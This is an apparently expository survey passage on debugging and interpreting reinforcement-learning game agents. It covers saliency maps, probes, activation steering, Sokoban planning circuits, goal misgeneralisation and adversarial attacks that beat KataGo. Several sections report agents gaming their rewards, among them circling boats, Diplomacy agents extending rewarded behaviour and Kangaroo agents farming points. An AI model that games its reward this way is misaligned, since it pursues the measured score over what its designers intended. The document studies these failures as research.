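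But the original agent had used Divine Rapier without this decline. The researchers think this is because they had introduced the item only after raising team spirit to 1, when all five heroes already shared their rewards equally. If they are right, the decline came from combining the item with low team spirit. Removing one factor at a time can identify a necessary part of such a combination, but finding the other part takes another test, in this case allowing the item from the start with team spirit at 1.

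### Automatic checkers

Some of this work can be automated. In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022) classified the faults they found in 761 posts and problem reports from Stack Overflow and GitHub, such as leaving out exploration or failing to restart the game after an episode. They also wrote DRLinter, which checks a program's code for such faults without running it. It found the faults in all 15 test programs, but the researchers had put them there themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar mistakes.

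Bouchoucha and colleagues' checker, RLExplorer, monitors the training run instead. It compares measurements from the run with the patterns that healthy learning should produce, and prints a warning with possible remedies when they don't match. It correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of faulty programs from Stack Overflow. In a test with 15 developers and experts, it identified 3.6 times as many defects as debugging by hand.

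Both checkers look for faults common to many projects. Neither can detect that a reward favours circling over finishing a race, because the code and the training record don't contain the designer's intentions. An agent that exploits a loophole may produce normal measurements.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines why a trait becomes more common during training. In policy-gradient training, a habit can spread because it earns reward itself or because it tends to occur alongside something else that does. Removing one part of the training and repeating the run can help separate these explanations, but each test requires another run. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework intended to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. These measurements would give researchers a shared basis for comparing and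 testing their explanations, which are now mostly qualitative. The researchers tested the framework on language models, so it is not yet clear how well it would work for game-playing agents.

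## Examining the trained network

A designer who has ruled out bugs and unsuitable settings may still not know why an agent makes a particular move. Researchers have looked for the reason inside the trained network, trying to find out which parts of the screen affect the agent's choices, which facts about the game the network keeps track of, what the agent is heading for, and whether it plans ahead.

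A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its *activations*, the intermediate results it calculates from each observation, change on every move. Many game networks are *convolutional*, meaning they slide small grids of weights, called *kernels*, across the picture. The results form *channels*, grids of activations laid out like the screen. If a channel responds to coins, a coin in the top left of the screen produces a high value in the top left of the channel.

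### Which parts of the screen matter

A *saliency map* shades a game image according to how strongly each region affects the network's output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) made these maps by blurring one small patch of the image at a time and running the network again. The network calculates a score for each action just before it turns the scores into probabilities. The saliency of a patch is half the sum of the squared changes in those scores.

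Suppose a Pong agent gives "up" a score of 2.0 and "down" a score of 1.0. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 0.5 and 1.5. The ball's saliency is half the sum of the squared changes, ½ × (1.5² + 0.5²) = 1.25. Blurring an empty patch changes only the score for "up", to 1.9, which gives a saliency of 0.005. With patches centred five pixels apart, an 80-by-80-pixel image takes 256 runs of the network. The same procedure works for the network's estimate of the return.

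The maps sometimes changed the researchers' minds about an agent. They could not tell from recordings alone whether their SpaceInvaders agent was aiming at single aliens or just spraying shots at dense groups. The maps highlighted one alien before each shot, which suggested that the agent was aiming.

Greydanus and colleagues also tested the method on agents with a known flaw. They trained agents to imitate an expert agent, and added pixels at the top of each frame that revealed the expert's move. Control agents saw random pixels there. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints. In a survey, 31 students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout. The share who picked the control agent as more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps.

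Using saliency maps, Greydanus and colleagues saw that several partly trained MsPacman agents responded to the corridors of the maze but not to the ghosts, which they failed to avoid. This led the researchers to check the rewards, where they found that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero. They suspected that this was too little information for the agents to learn that ghosts are dangerous. A designer could test that idea by adding a penalty and training again, but the researchers left such uses of the maps to later work.

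### Changing the game to test an explanation

A saliency map highlights a region, and a person then has to explain why it matters. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about game agents that used saliency maps as evidence. Researchers had backed only three of those claims with further experiments.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations, using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects and change the score. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball score quickly from above. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, so people had concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If that were true of this agent, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, the highlight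 depended heavily on the tunnel's position, becoming weaker when they moved the bricks left and stronger when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the pattern.

The other two stories came from Amidar, in which the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies. The maps highlighted the score display. Altering the displayed score harmed the agent's play, sometimes badly, but the saliency of the display stayed much the same whether the harm was large or small. The maps also seemed to highlight enemies more when they were close. When the researchers measured this over 1,000 frames and then moved the enemies, they found almost no relationship between distance and saliency.

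Part of the problem is that blurring produces pictures the game would never display, and a network's output for such a picture may reveal little about its normal play. The choice of method matters too. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five ways of making the maps on four games. One check was whether a map depends on the learned weights, since a map that looks the same after the weights are scrambled cannot explain what the agent learned.

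Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate possible explanations, then testing those explanations with experiments. The MsPacman case fits this advice well, since the map showed the researchers where to look and they could then check the reward function directly.

### Finding features and removing them

Saliency maps relate the input image to the network's output but don't show what happens in the layers between. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the middle layers of a network that plays CoinRun. The agent runs and jumps past saws and enemies to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. The game generates a new layout for every level.

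*Feature visualisation* is meant to show what a part of the network responds to. The usual method starts from random noise and adjusts the image to maximise that part's activation. On the CoinRun network this produced only clouds of colour. The researchers had more success collecting a few thousand frames from real play and picking out the patches that activated each feature most strongly. Some features responded to coins, others to saws or to enemies moving left.

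They combined this with *attribution*, which divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it. Suppose the network estimates a 95% chance of finishing the level, compared with a baseline of 80%. Attribution might credit 20 percentage points to a visible coin and subtract 5 for a nearby saw, which adds up to the 15-point difference.

The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one failure, an enemy briefly hid a saw while the agent was in the air. The network had no memory, so it chose its moves as if the saw had gone. The researchers also looked for moments when the advantage estimate was unusually high or low. At one of these, the predicted chance of success dropped from 94% to 85% for one step because the network had confused the crouching agent with a saw.

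To test whether they had identified the features correctly, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights of the next layer so that one feature no longer had any effect on it. They ran each version on 10,000 levels:

| Version | Levels failed because of saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other or several causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
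| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the saw feature made the agent much worse at avoiding saws and left its other skills intact. But the edited agent did much better than the original agent had when the saws were invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. A designer who finds one feature that detects an object may therefore not have found them all.

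### Varied levels make features easier to read

The same researchers found that they could interpret the network only if it had trained on many levels. They trained two networks on each of seven sets of levels, and two people judged how many of each network's features made sense. Averaging their published results gives the following:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
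|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its own training levels. A network trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each one lasted, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. With more levels, memorising stops working and the network has to detect the relevant objects.

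Hilton and colleagues call this the *diversity hypothesis* and consider it "highly unproven". Judgements of which features were interpretable were subjective, and for one network trained on 100 levels, one person found 52.5% of the features interpretable while the other found 8.75%. If the hypothesis holds, an agent trained on a single fixed map will be harder to examine than one trained on many, which designers can take into account before training.

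### Probes for chosen facts

A *probe* tests whether a network's activations contain a particular fact. In the key-and-door corridor, a designer could record the activations in 1,000 positions, label each position by whether the player holds the key, and fit a simple formula that predicts the label from the activations. If the formula also predicts the label in new positions, the activations contain that fact.

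McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to study DeepMind's chess program. AlphaZero learned by self-play and never saw a human game, yet the probes could predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Measurements at different stages of training showed that many of these concepts could first be predicted around the time the program's knowledge of openings was developing fastest.

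A probe can find only facts that someone thought to label. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts without naming them first. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They turned the concepts they kept into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters to study.

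A probe may be able to read a fact from the network even if that fact doesn't affect the agent's play. Suppose the corridor network also receives the colour of the walls and copies it into one activation, but all the weights out of that activation are zero. A probe would read the colour perfectly, but repainting the walls would never change the agent's moves. A probe can also work out the fact itself from information in the picture, so researchers train a second probe on the raw observation and check that it does worse. To find out whether the network uses a fact, they have to change the activations and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

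### Steering a maze-solving agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the trained network of an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere after training, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The reward had been correct in every training maze, so this is a case of goal misgeneralisation.

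The researchers used three distances to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese or the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to turn one way for the cheese and another for the corner, their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the walk.

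About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels out of 128 that responded to the position of the cheese. They then replaced the values in these channels with values from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mostly through the position of the cheese, but also carried some other information.

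Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value was often enough to make the agent ignore the real cheese and walk towards the matching part of the maze, though this did not work for every location. In small mazes without cheese, the average probability per step of walking directly to the chosen square was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. An agent with a probability of 0.65 at every step would complete a direct ten-step walk only about 1% of the time. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which means that the network had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

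Mini and colleagues also subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Removing this difference during play made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it a second time had no effect. A similar edit could draw the agent towards the top-right corner but could not keep it away. They could therefore weaken or strengthen some of the agent's goals without retraining, though they could not predict which edits would work.

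*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* is a follow-up study of a game with keys, locks and a gem. It says the most critical next step is to reproduce such findings in other games and networks.

### Looking for plans in Sokoban

The most complete account of how a game agent chooses its moves comes from research on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent gets −0.1 for each step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing. The rewards for pushing a box onto a target and off again cancel out, as they would with potential-based shaping.

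Several groups have studied DRC, a type of network that runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory from one move to the next. Its designers did not give it a simulator of the game or a search procedure, but it solves more levels if it can process the first image several times before moving. One would expect this if the network were planning, though rules of thumb might produce the same effect.

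Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the network's activations. For every square of the board, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict "never". Probes trained on the network's activations did far better than probes trained only on the picture of the board.

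Together, the predictions for all the squares formed paths from boxes to targets. The researchers could watch these paths develop before the agent moved. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several often grew at once. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the predicted paths became steadily more accurate.

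To test whether these plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They changed the activations to mark the short route as "never" and to point the agent, or the box, towards the long one. Making these changes in the last layer led the agent to walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

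### Predictions that do not control the agent

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran similar tests on standard difficult levels with a network of 1.29 million weights (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). They measured how well each probe predicted future events and how often editing the activations through that probe changed the agent's behaviour as intended. They scored the predictions with F1, which penalises both missed events and false alarms. A perfect score is 100.

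| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Successful edits, on average | Successful edits, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case result for the box probe counts an edit as successful if the researchers could make the box go in at least one other direction without getting it stuck. The probe for the next box predicted the future fairly well but gave the researchers almost no control over the agent, so a good prediction score is weak evidence that the network uses the information the probe reads.

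A failed edit doesn't prove that the network ignores a fact. The researchers changed only one square at a time, so the rest of the network still contained the old plan. Later work also found activations that controlled the agent's direction much better than this probe did.

### Why the agent walked in circles

The Sokoban agent sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, which looked like a fault because each step reduced its reward by 0.1.

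Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the loops gave the agent time to plan. Most loops began in the first five steps of a level, before a wrong push could do any damage. The plan read by the box probe grew by about 2.0 squares per step during loops and by 1.4 squares at comparable moments outside them. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early loops disappeared. They also replaced loops with pauses of the same length, and in at least 60% of levels the agent then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more.

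The rewards make looping worthwhile. A loop of four steps incurs a penalty of 0.4 and finishing a level earns 10, so, ignoring discounting, the loop increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points. A designer who raised the step penalty to stop the loops might have made the agent worse at the puzzle. Giving it a way to wait with a smaller penalty would have been safer. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained agents with a "do nothing" action that had a smaller penalty than moving, the agents used it in place of many of the looping steps. Some loops were probably accidental, and the agent also circled when a level had become unsolvable.

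### How the network builds a plan

The probes showed that the network had a plan but not how it made one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the process to particular weights. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 store parts of the plan. In a channel for "push right", for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box right from that square. Researchers can read the plan from these channels without a probe.

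A simplified example shows how the plan grows. Suppose a box in a corridor is on square 3 and its target is on square 7, so the agent has to push it right from squares 3, 4, 5 and 6. The network first marks the two ends of this path, squares 3 and 6, in the "push right" channel. One kernel then copies the mark on square 3 forwards to square 4, while another copies the mark on square 6 backwards to square 5. This completes the path in one round of copying, whereas copying forwards from the box alone would have taken three.

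Other kernels copy marks from one direction's channel to another's, so a path can turn. Their weights are smaller than those for going straight, so the path usually turns only when something blocks it. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that stop a path from growing through them. When a path reaches a dead end, these negative values also spread back along it and erase its last few squares, so another route can grow in its place.

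If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. This competition does not affect the separate channels the network keeps for moves more than about ten steps away, so the network can store a plan to push one box right across a square now and another box down across the same square later. A last group of channels picks the next move from the finished plan and passes it to the output.

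### Testing the account

Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps, leaving only what the network could work out from the current picture. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did the same to 37 randomly chosen plan channels, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels.

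They also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different move. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7%, respectively, for the probes from the 2024 paper. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely varied with the plan. The agent channels had a lower success rate partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box.

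The researchers also tested how the network handles dead ends by changing the negative values at a wall to positive ones. In one large level, the network then planned a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, the change stopped the network from abandoning a path in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found no sign that the plan channels record a route's length, although the penalty of 0.1 per step might suggest that the network compares routes and chooses the shortest. A short route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner, which in ordinary levels looks just like a preference for short routes. To check this explanation, they gave the network two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares missing. It chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter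 one two, it chose the shorter.

The network had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and on bigger ones the marks faded before the two ends of a long path could meet. In a test with long zigzag corridors, it failed on every board wider than 15 squares. The researchers multiplied some of the weights by 1.2, which allowed the network to solve boards up to 25 squares wide. Larger increases sometimes left the plan stuck in a loop.

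Four more networks trained with different seeds developed similar channels and kernels, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run. But the researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they do not know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. A different type of network might solve the same puzzles in another way.

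### Agents that are easier to read

Designers can also build an agent whose decisions people can follow, instead of examining a finished network. An agent with a *concept bottleneck* chooses its actions using only a list of named quantities. In Atari agents called SCoBots, one part finds the objects on the screen and another calculates relations between them, such as the distance from the ball to the paddle. A decision tree or set of rules then picks the action.

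*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that SCoBots performed competitively on every game tested and that their decision trees showed that a Pong agent relied on the opponent's paddle. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes a version that learns to find the objects without labelled examples. The main restriction is that the agent can use only what passes through the bottleneck, so if the list leaves out something important, such as the speed of a fireball, the agent has to play without it.

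In *distillation*, the designer records which action an ordinary trained network chooses in many states, then fits a simpler model to these examples. For the corridor game, the result could be a decision tree that checks only whether the player has the key. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes VIPER, a well-known method of this kind that turns strong agents into decision trees, which programs can also check for errors. The paper objects that explanations of agents often lack an objective assessment and give too little information about how robust a policy is.

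*ReShap* (2026) compares decision trees with two kinds of regression model, measuring how often each agrees with the original network and how much return it earns. A designer needs both figures because even a rare disagreement might lose the game. If a tree agrees with the network on 98% of moves and its errors are independent, it will differ about four times in a 200-move game and match the whole game less than 2% of the time. Adding branches improves the match, but few people could follow a tree with thousands of them. Even an accurate tree describes the network's behaviour only in the situations that occur in the recorded games, and the network may behave differently elsewhere.

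### Language models as writers and readers

Language models can also produce readable agents. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write strategies for multiplayer games as program code instead of training a neural network to find them. A programmer can read and debug such a strategy like any other script, but readable code can still contain a strategy nobody expected, as the cheese-collecting mouse showed.

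Language models can also help explain agents that others have trained. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that learned to play the version of Diplomacy in which players negotiate. They used summaries written by a language model together with *sparse autoencoders*, which split a language model's activations into many features that are easier to name. They then grouped these features to suggest what had changed during training.

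This revealed bugs in the game program and a form of reward hacking in which the agents extended rewarded behaviour to similar actions that earned nothing. In an automatic evaluation, 90% of the grouped features were significant. When the researchers added these findings to an untrained agent's instructions, its score rose by 14.2%. But these agents read and write text that a language model can summarise, whereas a network that turns pixels into button presses leaves no such record.

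### What a designer can expect to find out

Suppose a designer wants to explain why the racing car from the earlier examples circles through one gate. A saliency map could show whether the gate affects the car's steering. Each frame requires 257 runs of the network, including one on the unblurred image, so a recording of 2,000 frames needs 514,000 runs, which takes less than two minutes at 5,000 runs per second. The designer could then test the explanation by moving the gate.

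A probe could show whether the network keeps track of the gates it has already passed, but someone would first have to record and label a set of games. Bush and colleagues used 3,000 games to train their probes and 1,000 to test them. Steering takes longer because the designer has to find the right channels before editing them. Working out how the network chooses its path could become a separate research project. Researchers introduced the DRC network in 2019, and parts of it were still unexplained in 2025.

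For the circling car, a record of each reward term would be a better place to start than examining the network, since it would reveal the faulty gate rule sooner. Examining the network is more useful when the rewards look normal, as they did for the Sokoban agent that walked in circles, or when an agent fails to respond to something dangerous, like the ghosts in MsPacman.

The networks in the detailed studies were small:

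| Network | Approximate number of weights | What researchers could explain |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 0.36 million, calculated from its layers | Which objects one layer detects, and the causes of individual failures |
| Atari agents of Greydanus and colleagues | 1.1 million, calculated from their layers | Which parts of the screen affect the output |
| Sokoban | 1.29 million | Most of the process that builds a plan |
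| Maze | 3.5 million | Some of the channels that track one goal |

The football goalkeeper's network is no larger than these, but the Generals.io agent's network has more than four times as many weights as the maze network. Saliency maps and probes should still work at that size because they don't require understanding all the weights. An account as detailed as the one for Sokoban would be much harder to produce, and a designer with a release date to meet would probably learn more from testing the agent in altered games.

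## Testing the agent in changed situations

Several rules may lead an agent to the same moves in every game it has played, so a high training score can't show which rule it learned. To tell the rules apart, a designer needs a game in which they lead to different moves.

### Two rules that fit the same games

In the seven-square corridor, the key is always on square 1 and the door is always on square 7. An agent might learn to walk to the key and then to the door, or it might learn to walk to the left wall and then to the right wall. Both rules produce the fastest possible win, so more training in the same corridor would not favour either one.

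Suppose the agent can see the whole corridor and the designer moves the key to square 5. A key-seeking agent walks right and wins in four moves. A wall-seeking agent goes left first, but it steps on the key on its way back and wins in eight moves. Both agents win every game, so the designer would have to look at their paths to notice the difference.

Swapping the key and the door also makes the agents' win rates differ. The key-seeking agent walks to square 7 for the key and back to the door at square 1, winning on the tenth and last move. The wall-seeking agent reaches the door without the key, walks to square 7, picks up the key and stays there until time runs out.

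### A coin that moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports this kind of test on CoinRun, where the agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

*CoinRun* (2023) gives figures for a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels. With the coin in a random place, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent that ignored the coin still collected it in 55.50% of levels, just by running into it. The paper suggests that even the remaining 3.63 percentage points may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The training levels had different layouts, but the coin's position stayed the same, so the agent could not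 learn from them to look for it.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was aiming for the wall at the end of the level by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall in 114 test games and continued through it every time. However, its value network gave the highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to those estimates. A designer who examined only the value network would have concluded that the agent was aiming for the wall.

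Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. A rough calculation shows how little those levels affect the training score. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin finishes every ordinary level and collects 55.5% of the moved coins. Its success rate in training is

0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 55.5% = 99.1%

A designer could easily attribute the missing 0.9 percentage points to clumsy play. The training algorithm can still learn from this shortfall, because an agent that looks for the coin does far better on the altered levels.

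*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) builds on this difference between the average and the worst case. *Regret* is the gap between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. In the example above, regret averages 0.9 percentage points over all levels but 44.5 points over the levels with moved coins. The paper proves that an agent pursuing the wrong goal can come close to the best average return but not to the lowest possible worst-case regret. In experiments on small grid games, training on levels chosen by regret was more robust than training on levels chosen at random, though it did not always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

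How much variety an agent needs depends on the game. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then coped with coins placed anywhere. In the maze game, Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese from the top-right corner to random positions in a region around that corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

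### Wrong goal or wrong reward

Langosco and colleagues call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent still acts competently in a new situation, but gets a low return because it appears to pursue a different goal. In reward hacking, by contrast, the unwanted behaviour earns a high return.

Designers can tell whether the reward or the training levels caused an unwanted behaviour by scoring that behaviour with the training reward. In CoastRunners, a boat that circled scored more than one that finished the course, so the reward was at fault. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin got 0 instead of 10, so the reward was right and the training levels were at fault. Raising the coin's reward to 100 would not have helped, because running to the end of the level would still have earned as much as seeking the coin in every training level.

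An agent may also fail in a new situation because it can no longer play. Langosco and colleagues proposed a calculation to distinguish this from pursuing the wrong goal. It estimates whether an agent's path more likely came from a player heading for some destination or from a program that picks moves without one. In a small grid game, a path that led to the goal's old position was more than 99.9% likely to come from a goal-seeking player, compared with about 7% for a path that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, where designers have to judge by watching the agent play.

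The same unwanted habit can have either cause. Langosco and colleagues built a maze in which the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The corridor agent with the 0.3 bonus also collected too many keys, but its designer had rewarded each one.

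Sometimes training doesn't determine which generalisation is right. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line, but nothing in the training games indicated whether colour or shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

### Pong agents that watched the other paddle

Such problems occur even in Pong, where the player only has to move a paddle up and down to return a ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports that the decision tree of a Pong agent compared the heights of the two paddles and partly ignored the ball. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball with a short delay, so its height is more than 99% correlated with the ball's. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

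The researchers then hid the opponent but let it keep playing. Ordinary neural networks trained on the normal game dropped to the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible.

To show that the altered game was still playable, the researchers removed the opponent from the information available to one of their concept-bottleneck agents, which then learned to play both versions well. The paper describes the fault in the original networks as a misaligned goal, but it could equally be a loss of ability, because those networks could not even return the ball when the opponent was hidden.

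### Easier games that agents could not play

A harder game can make any player do worse, so a low score doesn't prove that the agent learned the wrong rule. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by testing agents on Atari games they had made easier or changed only slightly. They did not have the games' source code, so they changed values in the console's memory while the games were running. In their version of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

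They also tested about 130 people, each on one game. The participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes and then played the changed version for 15 minutes. The table gives scores in the original and changed games for people and for agents trained with PPO and with IMPALA, another policy-gradient method:

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
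| Pong | The opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway | All cars stand still while a chicken crosses the road | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout | The paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| SpaceInvaders | The shields are three pixels further right | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
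| MsPacman | A different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games in the study. IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary networks, lost more than half its performance on 10 games. Concept-bottleneck agents with decision trees did better, losing less than 30% on 9 games, but they also struggled with most changes to how a game works.

The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they always played the changed version last and so had had more practice. They could also keep learning during the test, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. These advantages can't explain why the agents did so much worse in easier games.

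The drops in score don't all have the same cause. In Breakout, the agent apparently failed to recognise a ball of a different colour. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points. According to *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Removing the monkeys took away the agents' source of points and exposed a fault already present in the original game's reward. A designer therefore needs to watch the failed games as well as compare the scores.

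### A weak Go player that beats a superhuman one

All these tests rely on someone guessing which change will cause trouble. Designers can instead train an opponent to look for weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes training such an opponent against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

The attacker trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could look up which moves KataGo's network would favour in any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

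KataGo improves its moves by searching ahead, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before it loses the ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

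KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. KataGo's training rewarded winning, which was the intended goal, so a badly chosen reward did not cause the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that self-play caused it, because an agent that plays only opponents like itself may never have to correct a mistake they share.

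### Whether the defences held

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and the attacker started winning again with a slightly different ring.

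Tseng and colleagues tested newer versions of KataGo and two further defences. For one of these, they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table includes results from both papers:

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
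|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, retrained attacker | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, retrained attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, also trained on the newer attacks | Ring, retrained attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
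| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The program with the vision transformer also lost to ring attacks.

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it had trained against, and new attackers needed more computation when the defender searched further ahead. But the new attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% as much computation as the defender. People can easily defend against all the ring attacks once they know the idea, but learning to handle one kind of ring did not reliably help KataGo against the next.

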